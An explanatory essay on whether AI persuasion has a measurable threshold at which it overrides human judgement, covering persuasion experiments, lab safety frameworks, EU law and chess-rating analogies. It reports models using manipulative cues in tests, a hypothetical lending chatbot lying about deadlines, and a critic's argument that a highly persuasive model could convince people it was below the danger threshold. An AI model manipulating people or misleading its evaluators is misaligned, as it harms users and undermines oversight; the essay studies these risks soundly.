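# Is there a measurable threshold at which AI persuasion overrides human deliberative control?

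## The question, and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion is changing what a person believes, wants or does by communicating with them. A doctor who talks a patient into an operation by explaining a scan is persuading, and so is a swindler who tells a false story about an inheritance. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue for almost any position in fluent conversation, and researchers have spent several years testing how persuasive they are. One worry is that AI persuasion might have a threshold, a level of capability beyond which the judgement of the listener (anyone being persuaded, whether in speech or in writing) stops affecting the outcome. Whether such a threshold exists is a separate question from whether AI persuades well, though public debate often treats them as the same.

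Much of this debate started with a phrase from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In a social media post on October 25, 2023, he predicted that AI would become capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this could have "very strange outcomes" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, Fox News). He did not explain in the post what would make persuasion superhuman.

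Altman came back to the subject two years later, on stage with the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. This time he described a scenario in which the whole world talks to a single model, and the model subtly convinces people of something without anyone having intended it. He also recalled advice never to believe that propaganda doesn't work on you, because its makers just haven't found the right thing for you yet. Cowen countered that a professor's experience suggests people are pretty hard to persuade.

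*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems moved people's opinions further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. On October 19, 2026, Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, wrote that many people were going to get "one-shotted" by super-persuasive superintelligences, and that he might be among them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) discusses this post alongside Altman's from three years earlier. "One-shotted" is gaming slang for being defeated by a single blow. *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (EconoTimes, 2026) pointed out that Musk neither defined the term nor gave an example of anyone it had happened to.

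### Two claims under one name

"Superhuman persuasion" can mean that an AI persuades better than the best human persuaders under the same conditions (comparative superiority). It can also mean that the AI succeeds however strongly the listener resists and whatever reasons they have to refuse (override).

People who follow the research mostly use the comparative sense. Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 414*, announced that "superpersuasion is here", citing an experiment in which a model outperformed human persuaders. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, sorts persuasive ability into tiers and reserves the top one, "genuinely superhuman", for an AI that is meaningfully better in several important ways than the very best people, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political talk. Both writers are comparing persuaders. Musk's remark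 and Altman's advice concern the person being persuaded, and they lean towards the override sense, or at least towards the idea that everybody has a weak spot.

An AI can have comparative superiority without override. Suppose a car dealership sells through a chat window on its website. Of every hundred visitors who open a chat, an ordinary salesperson sells a car to 10. With the same stock and prices, the best salesperson in the country sells to 20, and an AI sells to 26. The AI outsells the best human, but 74 visitors still leave without a car. Many of them have a reason: the bank has turned down the loan, the boot won't take a wheelchair, or a cousin is selling the same model for less. Others just close the window. This isn't override, because the visitors' circumstances and judgement still determine who buys.

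The gap between the claims could even widen as the AI improves. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that it is easiest to persuade someone to do something when it is in their interest, because the persuader can then present true evidence that it is. A sufficiently intelligent AI might be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both sides. At the dealership, such an AI would be exceptionally good at matching visitors to cars. It would sell more cars than anyone, and its sales would follow the visitors' reasons more closely than a human's do. Binder offers this as a lower limit on how persuasive AI could be, so the argument doesn't rule out additional, less welcome methods.

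So a success rate is poor evidence for or against override. A dealer who gave cars away might "persuade" 95 visitors in a hundred without bypassing anyone's judgement. A rate of 26 in a hundred could include a few people who had every reason to refuse, had firmly decided to refuse, and bought the car anyway. Finding out would require studying those individual buyers.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

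Most of the evidence comes from small variations on one experimental design. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a version with 76,977 people, and the 2026 studies use the same basic design.

Each participant rates their agreement with a statement, usually about politics, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a treatment or control group. Participants in the treatment group have a text conversation, typically about ten minutes long, with a persuader who argues for a fixed side. Those in the control group chat with an AI about a neutral topic. Afterwards everyone rates the same statement again. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's, in percentage points (pp).

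Random assignment matters because people differ in how firmly they hold a view, how much they know about it and how easily they change their minds. If participants chose their own group, the more open-minded might choose the debate. Random assignment spreads all such differences roughly evenly, so any gap between the groups at the end must come from the conversations or from chance.

The control conversation accounts for changes in ratings that persuasion didn't cause. People may keep thinking about a policy after answering a question about it. Someone who set the slider at 3 will often set it at 10 the second time, for no particular reason. A pleasant chat with a computer may also make people more agreeable in general. These changes happen in the control group too, so subtracting its change from the treatment group's removes them.

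An invented example with ten people shows the arithmetic. The statement is "The council should close the High Street to cars." Five talk to a persuader who supports it, and five chat with an AI about cooking.

| Group | Ratings before | Ratings after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader | 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 | 30, 52, 62, 72, 84 | 50 | 60 |
| Cooking chat | 25, 35, 50, 65, 75 | 27, 38, 52, 66, 77 | 50 | 52 |

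The people who met the persuader went up by 10 points on average. But the cooking group went up by 2 without hearing about traffic, so the persuasive effect is 60 − 52 = 8 pp. With only ten people, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so real studies recruit thousands and report a 95% confidence interval around each effect. This range is calculated so that, if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. Real groups also rarely start at exactly the same average, so analysts adjust for the first rating.

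Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses a conversation with a barman to show how large a shift of about 10 points is. That is roughly the average shift in the 2025 experiments. In the example, a customer comes in mildly against beer and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

Percentage points (pp) can mislead readers because they refer to different things in different studies. On an agreement scale, an effect of 10 pp means that the average rating moved by 10 points out of 100. When the outcome is signing a petition, it means that 10 more people in every hundred signed. When participants can give away part of a £1 bonus, it means that they gave 10 pence more on average. These measures can't be converted into one another, so there is no useful sense in which 10 pp on one outcome is the same size as 10 pp on another.

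### What an average hides

If the five people who met the persuader on the High Street had instead given final ratings of 70, 40, 50, 60 and 80, the average would still be 60 and the effect would still be 8 pp. But one person would have gone from 20 to 70, from firm opponent to supporter, while the other four would not have moved. In the original example, everyone moved a little.

If the five people voted, with anything above 50 counting as a yes, the original version would give four votes to one in favour. The version with one dramatic convert would give three to one, with one person undecided. Many small shifts can therefore matter more than one conversion, provided enough people start near the middle.

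For the question of override, though, the listener who changed their mind dramatically matters most. The persuader may have bypassed this person's judgement, or the person may have changed their mind for a good reason, having just learned that the street has the worst accident record in town. Researchers can't tell from the average which happened, or even that such a listener exists. They can learn more by reporting results for separate subgroups, or by counting how many initial opponents end up as supporters, as Hackenburg and colleagues do in the contest with expert humans. These methods recover only some of the missing information, because individual ratings are noisy and nobody can observe how the same person would have answered after the cooking chat instead. Researchers therefore can't rule out override of a few listeners because the average effect is small, or conclude that it occurred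 because the effect is large.

### Saying, doing and staying persuaded

A rating on a slider is a stated attitude, which requires no commitment. Signing a petition with one's real name requires a little, and giving money requires more. If a persuader who was good at moving slider ratings were also good at getting signatures, researchers could measure stated attitudes and infer the effect on behavior.

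The best evidence so far suggests that AI's effect on people's opinions does not reliably predict its effect on their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both support for real petitions and willingness to sign them in the same experiments. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the effects on support and signing had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). With only 15 data points, the experiment could have missed a moderate correlation, but a second experiment with eight persuasion strategies found no significant correlation either. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but ranked last for getting signatures.

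One plausible reason is that the two outcomes involve different people. In the same data, opinions shifted mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from participants who already had. An AI can therefore get a sympathiser to act without changing their opinion, and a study that records only opinions would not detect this effect.

Most studies take the second rating within minutes of the conversation, so some of the immediate shift may be politeness. Unlike participants who chatted about cooking, those who have just sat through ten minutes of argument can guess which answer the researchers are hoping for. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues went back to participants in one of their 2025 experiments a month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. Politeness is unlikely to last that long, so the result offers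 some reassurance about the method, and for many purposes the remaining effect is a real change of attitude.

How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on the outcome in question. A fraudster needs the victim to stay persuaded only until the money is transferred. A campaign that wins over a voter in spring needs the effect to last until polling day, or has to keep persuading them. A threshold for one of these outcomes would not necessarily be a threshold for the other, so any claim that AI has reached a threshold has to specify the outcome.

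### The listener's side

The standard design tests an AI and a human persuader in the same experiment, and the difference between their effects is direct evidence about comparative superiority. Override is also a claim about listeners, so it involves two further concepts.

Resistance is anything in a listener that makes persuasion less likely, such as knowledge, counterarguing, distrust, training, or refusal to engage. It varies with the situation as well as the person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants argued back less and were persuaded more when they believed they were talking to an AI rather than a human, even though a language model wrote the replies in both cases.

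Deliberative control is a person's ability to weigh reasons and decide what to believe and do on that basis. Philosophers of autonomy disagree over exactly what this requires, but it is clearly not the same as keeping one's opinion unchanged. Someone in full control of their judgement may move 30 points because the argument was good and new to them, while someone whom a persuader has frightened or confused may not move at all. The 8 points in the High Street example could come from five people who had thought harder about traffic than ever before or, just as easily, from five people whom the persuader had worn down.

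## Thresholds that companies and lawmakers have written down

A threshold can be a level at which something changes in kind, such as the boiling point of water, or a level at which a rule requires someone to act, such as a speed limit, even if nothing changes in kind there. AI developers and the European Union have written several thresholds of the second type for persuasion, and some of the wording suggests that they also had a change in kind in mind.

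### OpenAI's four levels

In December 2023 OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, which set out how it would measure dangerous capabilities in its models and respond to them. Persuasion was one of the four risks it tracked, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. OpenAI (2023) graded persuasion risk by the content a model could produce.

| Level | How persuasive the content is | The danger OpenAI saw |
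|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are everywhere |
| Medium | Like typical human content, such as a reputable newspaper's op-ed or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Cheap help for scams, campaigns and biased journalism |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against "their natural interest" | A weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets |

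OpenAI committed to releasing a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was Medium or lower, and to developing it further only if that rating was High or lower.

Up to High, OpenAI compared the model with human persuaders, and worried mainly that a model could do the same work at almost no cost. It defined Critical instead by the effect on listeners, nearly all of whom would have to give way. That comes close to override. Yet OpenAI described this level as a "superhuman persuasive threat", a label that would also fit a model only somewhat better than the best human campaigner.

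The Medium threshold is fairly easy to test. Researchers can give some participants an op-ed, let others talk to the model, and compare the effects. The models in the 2026 contest moved opinions further than champion debaters did, so they have presumably passed it. The High threshold is much harder to test because OpenAI did not explain who counts as a change agent. Gandhi presumably qualifies, but much of his influence came from a mass movement and decades of reputation, which an online experiment can't reproduce.

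The Critical level is hard to test because "natural interest" is ambiguous. Suppose an AI talks 95% of participants into giving their £1 bonus to flood relief. If interest means money, the AI has passed a small version of the test, because they are all £1 poorer. But many of them may care about flood victims, in which case they have done something they value. A clearer test would ask people to do something that is bad for them by any standard, such as signing over their savings, but no ethics committee would approve it. Researchers would have to use small stakes and then argue that the result carries over to large ones. They would also need to recruit people who are hard to persuade, because "almost anyone" includes fraud investigators and people who have been warned. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

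### Why OpenAI dropped the category

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published that April, removed persuasion from the capabilities the company tracks. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and evaluations must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something that people could not have brought about with the tools of 2021, and it must be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

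OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria" without specifying which ones they failed. It added that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for laws on labelling AI-generated content. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also left persuasion off its new list of "research categories", for risks it considered too immature to track. One category on that list, long-range autonomy, does include a model's ability to carry out a long attack without direction, tricking people when necessary.

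Several critics thought the timing was bad. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, who called the downgrade a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, objected that persuasion could be existentially dangerous for particular people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments. A framework that counts harm in thousands of deaths doesn't easily account for that danger, which may have been part of her complaint.

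The fullest objection came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025). The only technical ground he could find for the removal was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts that people have less need to prepare for a harm they can notice and repair later. But somebody has to want to repair it, and the people who would have to act may be the ones the AI has persuaded. A model at the Critical level could presumably also convince its users that it was below that level.

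The argument is hard to dispute at that level, since it follows almost directly from the definition, but it is weaker at lower levels. In the 2025 experiment that measured persistence, more than half of a conversation's immediate effect had faded after a month, and if a persuader wins over only a minority, everyone else can still object. Mowshowitz thinks the problem starts well below Critical but offers no way to find out where.

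An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended OpenAI's decision. He considered persuasion difficult to evaluate before release, and more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a chemical weapon. This seems to me<br>

 the better defence, because the Critical level had no agreed test. It is also a reason to develop one, which is what OpenAI's research categories were for.

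OpenAI's handling of cyber risk shows how a written threshold can prompt a company to act. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that, based on its own evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the 2025 text, an equally alarming result on persuasion would not trigger the same procedure.

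### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Mowshowitz noted that similar frameworks at other labs had never included it. Google DeepMind (2025) then added harmful manipulation to its framework in September. By the following April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) listed it as one of three dual-use capabilities the company assesses, along with cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

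The current wording is in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations that the company has identified. The change must also be one that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind marks the level as exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

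Google DeepMind kept the category, though it shares some of OpenAI's confidence in society's defences. It recommends only moderate security against theft for a model at this level because it considers manipulation relatively slow to cause harm and social defences viable.

An alert threshold is set slightly below the level and is meant to warn the company that a model might reach the level before the next round of testing. When a model crosses the alert threshold, the company assesses it more closely with internal and external experts. If they conclude that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold. The framework gives no figure for the level or the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

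Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tests for the level. The company recruited 610 people online. Some talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them of a position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers measured changes of opinion and whether people would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were far below the alert threshold. The newer model used manipulative cues more often, but there was no sign that this made it more effective.

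Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes of belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. Odds are the number of people who changed their minds divided by the number who didn't. If 20 in every 100 flashcard readers change their minds, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives 0.9, or about 47 people in 100. If only 5 in 100 flashcard readers change their minds, the same ratio corresponds to about 16 in 100. So readers can't tell from the ratio alone how many people the model persuaded, and the card doesn't include the ratio that would have triggered the alert.

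Google DeepMind has continued this work with experiments on 10,101 participants, which it linked to the same capability level (Google DeepMind, 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a separate section on harmful manipulation, which includes independent external tests.

Google DeepMind distinguishes harm in the process of persuasion, where a model bypasses a person's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, such as lost money or a damaged democracy. Its framework concentrates on outcomes. The company counts manipulative cues, but relies mainly on the study of effectiveness to judge whether a model is near the threshold. A model that contributed to a disaster through ordinary arguments might therefore cross the threshold, but bypassing users' judgement over trivial matters would not be enough.

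### European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

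Suppose a lender's chatbot falsely tells some customers that an offer expires in ten minutes. Of those who see the false deadline, 9% take out a loan they can't afford, compared with 4% of those who don't see it. The lie is a deceptive technique that deprives customers of the time and facts they need to decide. If chance determined who saw the deadline, the difference suggests that about five of every nine people who saw it and took an unaffordable loan would otherwise have declined. Unaffordable debt can be a significant harm. An investigator could build a case from the chatbot's instructions, its conversations and the lender's sales data, without measuring how persuasive the model is in general.

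Article 5(1)(a) is therefore a rule about conduct, so a highly persuasive system can comply by using only honest arguments, while a crude one can break the rule with a single effective lie. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. It also uses EU consumer law to interpret "material distortion". Under that law, courts usually consider the likely effect on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and reasonably careful, a much less demanding test than "almost anyone". A separate prohibition in the Act covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

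The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most advanced ones can comply. In April 2025 Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy with a draft of the Code because it made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy optional. The final Code, published that July, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyber offence, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. A framework document on the website of METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, centres on the same four risks.

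The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at decision-makers in high-stakes positions. It specifically mentions long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Signatories must define their own measurable levels of this risk and explain which ones they would accept. OpenAI signed the Code, so it must assess manipulation for the European market even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

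### How the lines differ

| Line | Who must be persuadable | Against what | Outcome or process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical level (withdrawn) | Almost anyone | Their "natural interest" | Outcome |
| Google DeepMind, manipulation level | Enough people in high-stakes contexts to cause severe harm | Nothing specified | Outcome |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A person or a group | The decision they would otherwise have taken | Both |
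| Code of Practice | Large populations or important decision-makers | Nothing specified | Both, with levels set by each developer |

Because of these differences, the same AI can meet one threshold and fall far short of another. If an AI used forged bank statements to talk 3% of a bank's ten million customers into a worthless investment, and they lost an average of £20,000 each, the total loss would be £6 billion. The AI would be nowhere near OpenAI's Critical level, because 97% of customers kept their money. It would clearly break the AI Act, and it might well reach Google DeepMind's level, depending on what the company counts as severe.

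An AI might use accurate maps and sound engineering to persuade nearly everyone in a town to give up a week's wages for a flood wall. If "natural interest" means this month's income, that AI would reach the Critical level. It would not violate Article 5(1)(a), though, and the residents may be very glad to have the wall.

None of the four definitions includes resistance. To establish that override occurred, an investigator would have to know whether the bank customers who checked the statements, or who had firmly decided not to invest, were any safer than the other customers. Article 5(1)(a) comes closest because it concerns the ability to decide. But a court can find that a chatbot appreciably impaired that ability even if the people affected could still have refused and many did.

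## The comparison with chess, and what a threshold would look like

A club player who faces a modern chess engine will lose, and will still lose after a year of lessons. People who worry about override imagine listeners in the same position, where knowing more or arguing back harder would make no difference. Chess ratings predict how much a player's skill affects the result, so "no difference" has a fairly exact meaning in chess.

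### How skill fades from the result

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. If player A has the rating Ra and player B has the rating Rb, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

E is A's average score per game over many games, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point. It rises smoothly with A's rating lead, with no threshold, from 0.5 when the players are equal to about 0.91 at a lead of 400 rating points and about 0.99 at a lead of 750.

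The table applies the formula to two club players, one rated 2000 and the other 1600, as their opponents get stronger.

| Opponent's rating | Score of the 2000 player | Score of the 1600 player | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 2200 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 2600 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 3549 | 0.00013 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

The last opponent is the engine Stockfish 14, with the rating given in *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* The same essay lists Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, at 2853, so even he would expect only about 0.02 points per game against it. By the formula, an amateur rated 1100 would beat Carlsen once in 24,000 games, though such estimates are crude when the difference in ratings is this large.

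Against Stockfish, the 2000-rated player's extra skill makes almost no difference in any one game. Over a million games, though, this player would expect to score about 134 points, ten times the weaker player's 13 or so. Whether skill matters here depends on whether one cares about a single game or a million.

### The same idea applied to listeners

A simple model carries this over to persuasion. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment.

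Chance of yielding = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − r))

Here c is the persuader's strength, r is the listener's resistance, and e is about 2.718. When c and r are equal, the listener yields half the time. This is the Elo formula in other units, with one unit of c or r worth about 174 rating points. The next table compares a listener with r = 0 to a more resistant one with r = 2.

| Persuader's strength, c | Chance of yielding, r = 0 | Chance of yielding, r = 2 | Gap |
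|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.016 |

The persuader's success depends heavily on the listener at c = 1 and hardly at all at c = 6. Resistance stops mattering only near saturation, when almost everyone yields. The gap between the two listeners is just as small for the persuader in the first row, whom both turn down, so a small gap is meaningful only when the success rate is high.

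This model has no natural threshold, so anyone who wants one must choose a tolerance, the largest gap they will ignore. The threshold is about c = 4.8 for a tolerance of 5 percentage points, about 6.5 for 1 point, and about 8.8 for a tenth of a point. It also depends on the listener. A third listener with r = 5 would still refuse the c = 6 persuader about 27% of the time, so a threshold calculated for ordinary people might not hold for fraud investigators.

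Current systems seem far from saturation. In the contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. If the model is even roughly right, differences in resistance matter most when the success rate is near 50%.

### Three curves

The model assumes that success rises smoothly towards 100%. Success could instead jump suddenly at some level of persuader strength, or level off because some people never yield. These invented figures show what researchers might see if they tested increasingly strong persuaders on the same kind of listener.

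| Persuader's strength, c | Smooth saturation | Sudden jump | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 14% | 35% |
| 4 | 88% | 16% | 62% |
| 6 | 98% | 97% | 69% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 98% | 70% |

If persuasion success rises smoothly and then levels off, tests of today's models give fair warning about later ones. Resistant listeners are harder to persuade at first, but success with them gradually catches up to success with others. Google DeepMind's alert threshold relies on something like this curve. A jump in success, unlike smooth saturation, would be a change in kind. The models at c = 2 and c = 4 would look equally harmless, and the next would have a 97% success rate.

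The plateau column shows what happens if 30% of people never yield on this question, perhaps because of a religious commitment or because they have stopped listening. The other 70% behave as in the smooth column. Eventually, making the persuader stronger has no further effect, and the 30% have no threshold.

A single success rate isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because 70% could be a plateau or a point on the way up. Trying different arguments on the people who refused would help. Suppose 30 out of 100 refuse the first time. If everyone has the same 70% chance of yielding at each attempt, about 21 of those 30 will yield at the second, whereas none will if 70% is a plateau. Real results would probably fall in between, because people who refuse once tend to be more resistant.

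Persuasiveness can also level off for reasons unrelated to listeners. Bocconi University's *Persuasion scale* describes research in which larger models were only slightly more persuasive once a model could write a solid 200-word argument. That may reflect a limit on how persuasive anyone can be in 200 words, in which case a longer conversation could be more persuasive.

A smooth average curve doesn't rule out thresholds in particular people. Suppose every listener has a breaking point, below which they never yield and above which they always do. If these breaking points are spread across the population in the right way, the share of people who yield follows exactly the smooth curve in the table, even though each individual experiences a jump. To find individual thresholds, researchers would have to test the same person repeatedly with persuaders of different strengths, but that person would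 learn something each time.

An apparent jump can also be misleading. A voter whose support drifts from 45 to 55 out of 100 switches sides at 50, even though their judgement hasn't changed dramatically.

### Why near-universal success isn't enough

An AI could probably persuade almost everyone that 2 + 2 = 4, and stubborn people would agree about as often as suggestible ones. This wouldn't override anyone's deliberative control, because people can check the sum themselves.

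Override also means persuading people even when they have good reasons to refuse, so the obvious test is to have the same AI try to persuade people that 2 + 2 = 5. If it did equally well, the truth of the claim would make no difference to what people believed.

We can include this by adding one term to the model. Let g be the strength of the case for what the persuader wants, positive when the listener has good reasons to agree and negative when they have good reasons to refuse. The chance of yielding becomes 1 / (1 + e^−(c + g − r)). The following figures are for the listener with r = 2.

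| Persuader's strength, c | Good case, g = 4 | Bad case, g = −4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.7% | 95 points |
| 6 | 99.97% | 50% | 50 points |
| 12 | almost 100% | 99.8% | 0.2 points |

For a claim with little to be said for or against it (g = 0), the persuader at c = 6 seemed to make resistance irrelevant. Resistance matters again when the same persuader has a bad case, where the listener with r = 0 yields 88% of the time and the one with r = 2 yields 50%. An experiment on policy questions with respectable arguments on both sides could therefore find that resistance has stopped mattering, but that might not hold for a request that people hand over their savings. In this model, override requires a far stronger persuader than the results on easy claims suggest.

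Adding up reasons and resistance like this is a simplification. A persuader who frightens someone may weaken their ability to notice a bad case rather than outweigh it. *AI is not normal technology*, which is about AI generally, mentions people who harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. For some of them, good reasons to refuse may have had little force from the start. How far arguments alone can move a careful reasoner is a separate mathematical question.

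### How a listener differs from a chess player

A chess player who leaves the game loses it, but a listener who leaves a conversation keeps their opinion and their money. Listeners can also take time to decide or ask a friend.

Chess offers a hint of how much such freedoms might be worth, because some versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero now play humans without some of their pieces. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes an event in which strong players faced a version without one of its rooks and had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. The engine won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. In fast games, mostly with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move, it had won 39, drawn 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these versions, concluded that slow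 play improves human play by about 600 Elo points. By the Elo formula, that gain would raise the expected score of a player rated 600 points below the opponent from 0.03 points per game to 0.5.

Nobody knows whether a night's sleep does as much for someone considering a loan. Salespeople who insist that an offer ends today evidently think some customers would decline it after sleeping on it.

A listener also needs only the equivalent of a draw, because the persuader fails if nothing changes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which the engine started without its queen and its opponent without only a knight. Several grandmasters and many other masters tried to win a prize by outscoring the engine in fast games, and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded. Participants found draws fairly easy to get, since the engine would generally let them repeat moves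 when it was still far behind, but draws rarely helped them because the prize required a positive score.

The rules of chess are also fixed, so an engine can prepare by playing millions of games against itself. An AI can practise persuasion on simulated listeners, but this helps only to the extent that they resemble real people, and practising on real people is slow and expensive. Real people also change. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that when something gets in the way of people's goals, they analyse the obstacle and themselves and then behave differently, so a persuader has to keep adapting. The reader connected this to the halting problem, a theorem about the limits of what computer programs can work out. That connection is less convincing, because the theorem rules out a method that predicts every program,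 and predicting most people most of the time could still be possible.

Changes in listeners' resistance complicate the comparison with chess. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the possibility that people become stubborn in response to AI persuasion. In the model, if the persuader's strength rises from 1 to 6 while a listener's resistance rises from 2 to 7, the chance of yielding stays at 27% and the persuader never reaches the threshold. This resistance would have a drawback that a chess player's does not, because people who have learned to distrust every argument from an AI will also ignore the sound ones.

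A chess game has a clear winner, but a listener's agreement doesn't clearly count as a loss, because the listener may never act on it or may be better off for having agreed. A single rating also summarises a chess player fairly well, whereas a person who is immune to political argument may easily fall for an investment scam, so r would need a different value for each topic.

### Levels of superpersuasion

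If persuasion has no clear winning condition like checkmate in chess, "superhuman" persuasion could mean many things. People on AI safety forums have developed a scale of levels for describing how persuasive they think an AI could become.

| Level | What the AI could do |
|---|---|
| Below human | Convince people of a well-supported idea that it is explaining, but do worse than a good salesperson at most other things |
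| Ordinary human | Persuade as well as the best salesperson at a local dealership, or a friend who really wants something |
| Charismatic leader | Get people to devote their lives to a cause, as the most persuasive people in history have done |
| Mass-produced charisma | Do this to very many people at once, with different arguments for each |
| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible |
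| Arbitrary control | Make people do anything that their bodies are capable of |

Like OpenAI's old risk levels, this scale measures different things at different levels. The lower four levels compare the AI with human persuaders. An AI at the fourth level would be superhuman and could change the course of a country, but each listener would still be as able to refuse as a human leader's followers are. Override begins at the hypnotic level, for some acts, and is complete only at the top level.

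One argument for the top level is that if a person is physically able to do something, some state of their brain would make them do it, and perhaps the right words or sounds could produce that state. Image-recognition systems and language models have weaknesses like this. Someone who knows a model's internal numbers can often construct an innocent-looking input that produces a specific output. But an AI talking to a person doesn't have the equivalent numbers for their brain. It sees only what they type and perhaps their face, and the brain may be as chaotic as the weather. Experimenters have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they had to make the neurons sensitive to light and shine light on the brain, and a seizure is a much cruder result than a decision.

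Hypnosis by humans provides little support for the level named after it. It works on willing, suggestible people, and hypnotists generally can't make people harm themselves or others. Extending hypnosis from willing subjects to unwilling ones may be far harder than extending it to slightly less willing ones.

### Is there a low ceiling?

The economist Bryan Caplan has said he is confident that no intelligence could put together ten words that would make him kill himself, because words don't work that way. Most people will probably agree with him about that case, but it combines a very short message with about the most extreme act there is. A persuader might succeed with ten weeks of conversation, and most of what it could want from Caplan is far less extreme.

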